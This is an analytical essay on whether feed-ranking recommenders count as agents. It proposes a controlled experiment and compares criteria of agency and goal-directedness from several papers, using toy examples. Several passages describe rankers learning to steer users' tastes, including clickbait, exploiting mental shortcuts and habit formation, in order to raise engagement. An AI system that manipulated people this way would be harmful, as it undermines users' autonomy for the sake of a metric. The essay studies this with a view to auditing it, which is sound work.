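Suppose that a longer study did find that a ranked feed changes its users' tastes. This would be evidence of influence, but a ranker with no incentive to change anyone could have caused it, as the simulations of drifting interests showed. To find out whether training selected for the influence, an experiment has to vary the training as well as the feed. A platform could do it like this:

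1. Engineers train two rankers on the same logs. Both learn from each user's immediate response and from engagement over the next two months. For the first ranker, the later engagement is that of the user who saw the item. For the second, it comes from a user with a similar history who did not see it, so an item earns nothing for changing the person who sees it.
2. They compare what the two rankers show to new users, whom neither has had a chance to influence.
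3. They randomly assign new users to one of the two rankers for a year. A third group gets a chronological feed and a plain list of the topics and accounts that the first ranker tends to recommend.
4. At the end, everyone gets the same random feed for several weeks, and researchers record what people choose and what they say they want.

The second ranker serves as a placebo, since its training is just as noisy and has an equally long time horizon. The third group helps distinguish changes in what users want from changes in what they know. If a woman on the first ranker now watches cycling because she learned races were on, people who only got the list should start watching it too.

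| Choices for new users | Tastes after a year | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Both ranked groups changed equally | The influence is a side effect |
| Different | The first ranker's users changed more | Training may have selected for the influence |
| Different | No group changed | Training selected for something else, such as informing people |

The middle case would be the most interesting and the hardest to interpret, because the first ranker might have learned to pick informative items that raise later engagement, and those items might also have changed people's tastes. The mobile game described earlier has the same problem, since players' opinions and skills changed together. Researchers could reduce it by using quizzes to find equally informative items, then checking whether the first ranker picked items more often when they changed tastes more.

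A company could use the same design to test the effects of how it chooses rankers. It would develop two lines of myopic rankers for a year. In the first line, it would choose each new version by users' return visits over a month, and in the second, by immediate responses from people who had just joined. If the first line changed its users more than the second and showed new users different items, the company's A/B tests would be a plausible cause.

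Such an experiment would need about 2(2.8/d)² people in each of its two groups to have a good chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between them. That is roughly 17,000 people per group for a difference of 0.03, similar to the effects in the political experiments, and 157,000 for a difference of 0.01. The difference between two rankers could easily be that small, since both would influence people to some extent. A large platform could enroll that many users, but outside researchers using a browser extension would struggle to recruit them and can't retrain the platform's ranker.

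## What each criterion of agency says about feed ranking

Even if an experiment showed exactly what a ranker's training had selected for, people could still disagree about whether to call the ranker an agent, because they use different criteria. The disagreement is easier to follow if everyone judges the same four systems:

- A frozen click model predicts each user's next click and sorts posts by that prediction. Its parameters stay fixed.
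- A retrained click model is the same ranker together with the process that keeps fitting it to new clicks. Nobody chooses between versions by A/B test.
- A long-horizon ranker has learned to maximize engagement over many steps, and its parameters are now fixed too.
- The company includes its rankers, its tests and its staff.

### What the builders intended

Both click models are tools by design, since engineers build them only to predict. The long-horizon ranker is harder to classify. Its serving the company's purposes doesn't rule out agency, since a sales agent serves them too. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) borrows from principal-agent theory, in which a principal hands a task to an agent without specifying how to do it. Engineers do this when they reward a ranker for later viewing and leave it to learn which videos lead to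 that viewing. By that standard they have built an agent, even if they describe it as a way of selecting videos.

Founders also delegate to their company. They expect it to find its own ways of earning money, so it is an agent by design even though it works for its shareholders.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several strategies for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics and what the system is made of. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, illustrate the difference with Dennett's examples. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so the physical stance works better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when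 it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take Dennett's view to be that people may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. All four systems meet this criterion, though with different goals. A political party that posts on Facebook has no access to the ranker's parameters, but it can predict fairly well what will spread by assuming that the ranker wants comments. Assuming that a click model wants to change people would predict its behavior less well. In the two-item example, that assumption would lead us to expect the model to show new users item B, but it shows them item A.

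The verdict on the click models is doubtful because an engineer can make better predictions with what Dennett called the design stance, which means predicting that a thing will work as its designers meant it to. An engineer who knows that the software sorts by predicted clicks can predict the feed without mentioning desires, and can also predict what happens when the click estimates are wrong. The intentional stance is still useful to outsiders who don't know how the software works.

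### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of explanation. A device follows a rule that leads from inputs to outputs. An agent does whatever best serves some goal, with occasional mistakes. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behavior) = G / (G + D),

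where G is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over the goals that an agent might have, and D is its probability averaged over the rules that a device might follow.

The researchers tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with colored balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the result favored the agent explanation by more than 900 to 1. When it ran in circles, the result strongly favored the device explanation. The result also favored the device explanation when the triangle followed the walls, because "turn when there is a wall in front" explains that path more simply than a desire to avoid walls does.

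The two-item example is small enough for the same calculation. Suppose an observer sees a ranker choose for ten new users and for ten who have already seen B. The observer considers every rule that shows B with one fixed probability to new users and another to the rest. The observer also considers two possible goals, getting the most clicks at the next step and getting the most clicks over ten steps. A click model shows A to all the new users and B to the others. D is then 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121, and G is almost exactly 1/2 × 1/21, or 1/42, because only the next-click goal fits. The probability that the ranker is an agent is therefore 74%. A long-horizon ranker, which shows B to everyone, has the same probability of being an agent, but the ten-step goal is the one that fits.

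Now suppose item A goes stale and its click probability falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The observer records ten more choices of each kind and repeats the calculation on all forty choices.

| Ranker | Shows new users after the change | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen click model | A | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| Retrained click model | B | More than 99.999% |
| Long-horizon ranker | B | 84% |

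The two click models were indistinguishable until conditions changed. The long-horizon ranker's score hardly moves, because B was already its best choice.

These figures depend heavily on what the observer considers possible. The calculation assumes that an agent would know A's new click rate, so an observer who allowed for an agent with outdated beliefs would be less sure that the frozen model was a device. An observer who thought of the rule "show whatever got the most clicks last week" could explain the retrained model as a device too. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative to the observer. One of their examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network only reacts to the board position, but describing it mechanically would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. A real feed ranker looks much the same to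 anyone who doesn't know how it works.

Kenton and colleagues object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock that happens to block a pipe for an agent. They also point out that the method gets little evidence from a system with few possible behaviors. The 74% above is an example, since the click model's choices fitted the next-click goal perfectly.

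The company also looks like an agent on this test, although one of its teams might not. If a team launches every version that raises return visits, it is following a rule as simple as the wall-follower's. But companies also replace their rules, as YouTube did when it switched from clicks to watch time. We can predict that switch from a goal such as keeping viewers, but not from a fixed launch rule.

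### Whether the system would have adapted

The frozen click model fails the counterfactual adaptation test. The retrained model passes for the next click but generally not for users' later tastes, and the company passes for return visits. Whether the long-horizon ranker passes usually depends on whether one includes its training.

The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes. Kenton and colleagues show that if a diagram omits an agent's ultimate goal, their method will label that goal's nearest causes as the goal instead. Someone who diagrams Facebook's decisions without revenue would therefore conclude that the company wants return visits for their own sake.

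### A model of the user's future

Another criterion requires a system to contain a model of the user's future state and to search over it for the best action. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, begin with something close to this. They define an intelligent software agent as a program that one can describe as using a model of its environment to achieve its goals, while learning from the results. In the idealized version, the agent computes the expected utility of each action a in state s,

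EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) · U(a, s′),

which adds up the utility of each possible next state s′, weighted by its probability, and then takes the action with the highest total. For a recommender, the environment is a person and the utility might be clicks.

The frozen click model computes a minimal version of this sum, with two outcomes, a click and no click, and the sorting code picks the post with the highest value. But nothing in the model represents what the user will be like next week, even after retraining, so it fails the stricter criterion.

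The long-horizon ranker may fail too, even though it has the strongest incentive to change people. Q-learning, for example, estimates an action's total reward without representing the events that lead to it. Burr and colleagues say there is usually no reason to expect an artificial agent to compute the outcomes of all its actions, since simple rules of thumb can work well. AlphaGo's policy network can play strongly without searching through future moves, so a criterion that requires search would count the full program as an agent but exclude the network, although both play to win. Of the rankers described earlier, the experimental music recommender that simulates a listener's next responses comes closest to passing. The company passes more clearly, because its staff project future use and choose between plans on that basis.

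One can agree that every recommender is an agent in Burr and colleagues' sense and still reject Russell's argument. In their account, a recommender benefits from steering users because its reward depends on what users do. It could steer them by offering something attractive, exploiting mental shortcuts, deceiving them with clickbait, or making them watch an advertisement first. None of these requires changing what anyone wants. Burr and colleagues treat addiction and changed beliefs as second-order effects, which may come from unintended feedback loops.

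### Agency by degrees

According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), Wooldridge and Jennings distinguished weaker and stronger notions of agency in 1995 and wrote that the term "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition". The weaker notion required autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses to the environment and some initiative. The stronger one added human-like properties such as belief and obligation.

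Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that make an algorithmic system more agentic, especially in combination:

- underspecification, or how far it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact, or how far it affects the world without a human in between;
- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if built to achieve a measurable objective;
- long-term planning, or how far it makes decisions that depend on one another or predicts a long way ahead.

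Every feed ranker scores high on directness, because nobody checks a feed before it appears. The click models also act as if they were built for a measurable objective, but they score low on long-term planning. The long-horizon ranker scores high on all four criteria. Chan and colleagues add that even a simple predictor becomes more agentic if its training leads it to shift users' interests instead of just predicting them better, as in Krueger's experiments. They don't rate companies, because their criteria apply only to algorithmic systems.

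The list doesn't say how much each characteristic counts. MacDermott and colleagues offer a number instead. For a given goal, they assume that a system chooses each option with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility),

where β expresses how reliably it pursues the goal, and they pick the β that best fits its behavior. The score is the average log-probability that this model gives to the system's actual choices, minus the log-probability of a random guess. A mouse that always steps toward the cheese when it could go left or right scores ln 2, or 0.69. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

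Suppose we score rankers on the four cases used earlier to illustrate the adaptation test, treating each as an equally common kind of new user. All four kinds click on A half the time. The probability that they click on B rises from 0.4 to 0.7 for the first kind, stays at 0.4 for the second, rises from 0.6 to 0.7 for the third, and stays at 0.6 for the fourth. Each ranker picks one item to show for ten steps.

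| Ranker | Score for clicks at the first step | Score for clicks over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Click model | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Long-horizon ranker | 0.13 | 0.69 |

Both rankers are as goal-directed as they can be, but toward different goals. They differ only because of the first kind of user, for whom the two goals conflict. Without those users, the rankers would make identical choices, and each would score 0.69 on both goals.

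MacDermott and colleagues note that an investigator might suspect a recommender of trying to influence users' preferences without knowing in which direction. For such cases, they search over many possible goals and report the highest score. They also prove that if a system affects a distant outcome only through certain nearer variables, it must score at least as high on those variables as on the outcome. So instead of waiting months, an auditor could look for signs of a long-term goal in what changes by the next day. For a feed, however, the nearer variables include the user's tastes, which are hard to measure.

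The score has other limits. Calculating it requires running different policies in the same environment, which a platform can do but an outsider generally can't. The score can be misleadingly low if nobody thinks to measure what the system pursues. A system that reliably does badly at a goal counts as no less goal-directed than one that does well, unless one adds a minus sign to its score. Since the score measures behavior only under the conditions tested, it might not predict what happens when they change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network could help with this, but in 2024 they considered such methods still at a very early stage.

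### The verdicts together

| Criterion | Frozen click model | Retrained click model | Long-horizon ranker | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders' intent | Tool | Tool | Agent, arguably | Agent |
| Intentional stance | Agent for the next click, to outsiders | Agent for the next click, to outsiders | Agent for later engagement | Agent for revenue and engagement |
| Agent or device | Device, once conditions change | Agent for the next click | Probably an agent for later engagement | Agent |
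| Counterfactual adaptation | Not an agent | Agent for the next click | Usually only together with its training | Agent for return visits |
| Model of the user's future, and search | Not an agent | Not an agent | Usually not an agent | Agent |
| Degrees of agency | Goal-directed, no long-term planning | Goal-directed, no long-term planning | High | Not rated |

Only the company gets the same result under every criterion that applies to it. A click model qualifies as an agent pursuing the next click under some criteria, but it doesn't qualify as an agent that aims to change its users under any of them. Russell's claim is therefore much stronger than the claim that rankers are agents, and evidence that rankers are agents does little to support it.

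### Drawing the boundary

The results in two rows of the table change if a click model is assessed together with its retraining process. A company that wants to look harmless and a critic could therefore disagree and both be right, because the company could assess only the frozen model while the critic assesses the whole business.

Nearly any system will include an agent if we draw its boundary widely enough. A printed bus timetable together with the planners who revise it would adapt if passengers behaved differently, but that isn't evidence that the timetable itself is an agent. A more informative test is whether an aim could still be pursued if someone replaced the ranker. If Facebook switched to a chronological feed, its staff could still pursue return visits by sending notifications, so that aim doesn't depend on the ranker. But no employee chooses posts for individual users, so if a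 feed changes one user's tastes because the change makes her come back, the part of the system that selects for that change must be in the software.

The same approach helps when one agent contains another. A company that contains a long-horizon ranker may contain a second agent, but counting two is useful only if their aims can diverge. Kenton and colleagues' method merges a person and a robot that share a goal into a single agent, and it would presumably also merge a company and a ranker that maximized the same measure of engagement. Facebook's notification experiment shows how their aims could diverge. A system trained on the early rise in engagement would keep sending extra notifications, while a company that cared about the fall over the year would stop it.

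### From side effect to aim

A ranker can influence people without aiming to, as the simulations of drifting interests showed, but a side effect can become an aim. Suppose a click model happens to show posts that start a habit. The company then begins to choose between versions by monthly visits, and keeps this one because the habit brings people back. Users see the same feed as before, but if an engineer removed those posts, the company's tests would now favor versions that brought the habit back.

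The model's parameters don't change on the day the company adopts the new test. Its behavior is also the same, so Orseau's and MacDermott's methods give it the same score as the day before. The result of the adaptation test does change, but only for the larger system that includes the company's choice. So a change in training can make the same model part of a system that aims to change people, without making the model itself more of an agent.

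Someone predicting the system's effects from its builders' intentions would miss this change if nobody at the company knew about the habit. Intentions can predict some effects, such as the drop in time spent after Facebook's 2018 redesign, but they didn't predict the Polish party's reported shift to negative posts. They seem to predict what a company measures reasonably well and other effects poorly.

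Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" partly to challenge the idea that developers fully control what their systems do. They share critics' concern that talk of AI agency hides the people responsible, but they disagree that AI agency is a myth. They compare a developer to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. On this view, Facebook would be just as responsible for polarizing people if its recommender system were an agent as it would be if the system were a tool.

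### Whether the word adds anything

One could object that the word "agent" is unnecessary once the incentives and effects are known. If a company's records show that it trained a ranker on two months of engagement, and an experiment shows that the feed changes people's tastes, it is hard to see what else there is to find out. Calling the ranker an agent might only encourage people to imagine a mind. The objection is clearly right about the broadest definitions, since knowing that a ranker is an agent in the sense that a thermostat is one helps us predict almost nothing about it.

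The best reply is that two rankers with the same effects today can behave differently after a change. Suppose that new users click on B 60% of the time when first shown it and 70% of the time after that. The click model and the long-horizon ranker both show B, so they affect users in the same way. A regulator then has B removed as harmful, leaving A, which gets clicks 50% of the time, and a new item C, which gets clicks 35% of the time at first and 65% afterwards. After retraining, the click model shows A and stops influencing users. The long-horizon ranker shows C, because ten showings of C bring 6.2 clicks and ten of A bring 5.0, so it continues to influence users.

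The objector can answer that this could already be predicted from the training targets. That is true in so small an example, but in a real system an incentive can exist without the ranker having learned to act on it. Calling the ranker an agent with respect to later engagement, in the sense of the adaptation test, adds that it has learned to act on the incentive and would find another way to increase later engagement if the current one stopped working. The objector is right that we could say this without the word "agent", but a list of incentives and present effects would not contain the same information. Outsiders often don't even have that list, because they don't know how a company trains its ranker or chooses between versions. For them, what a feed shows after someone removes a harmful item may be the best available evidence of which outcomes the system has learned to produce.
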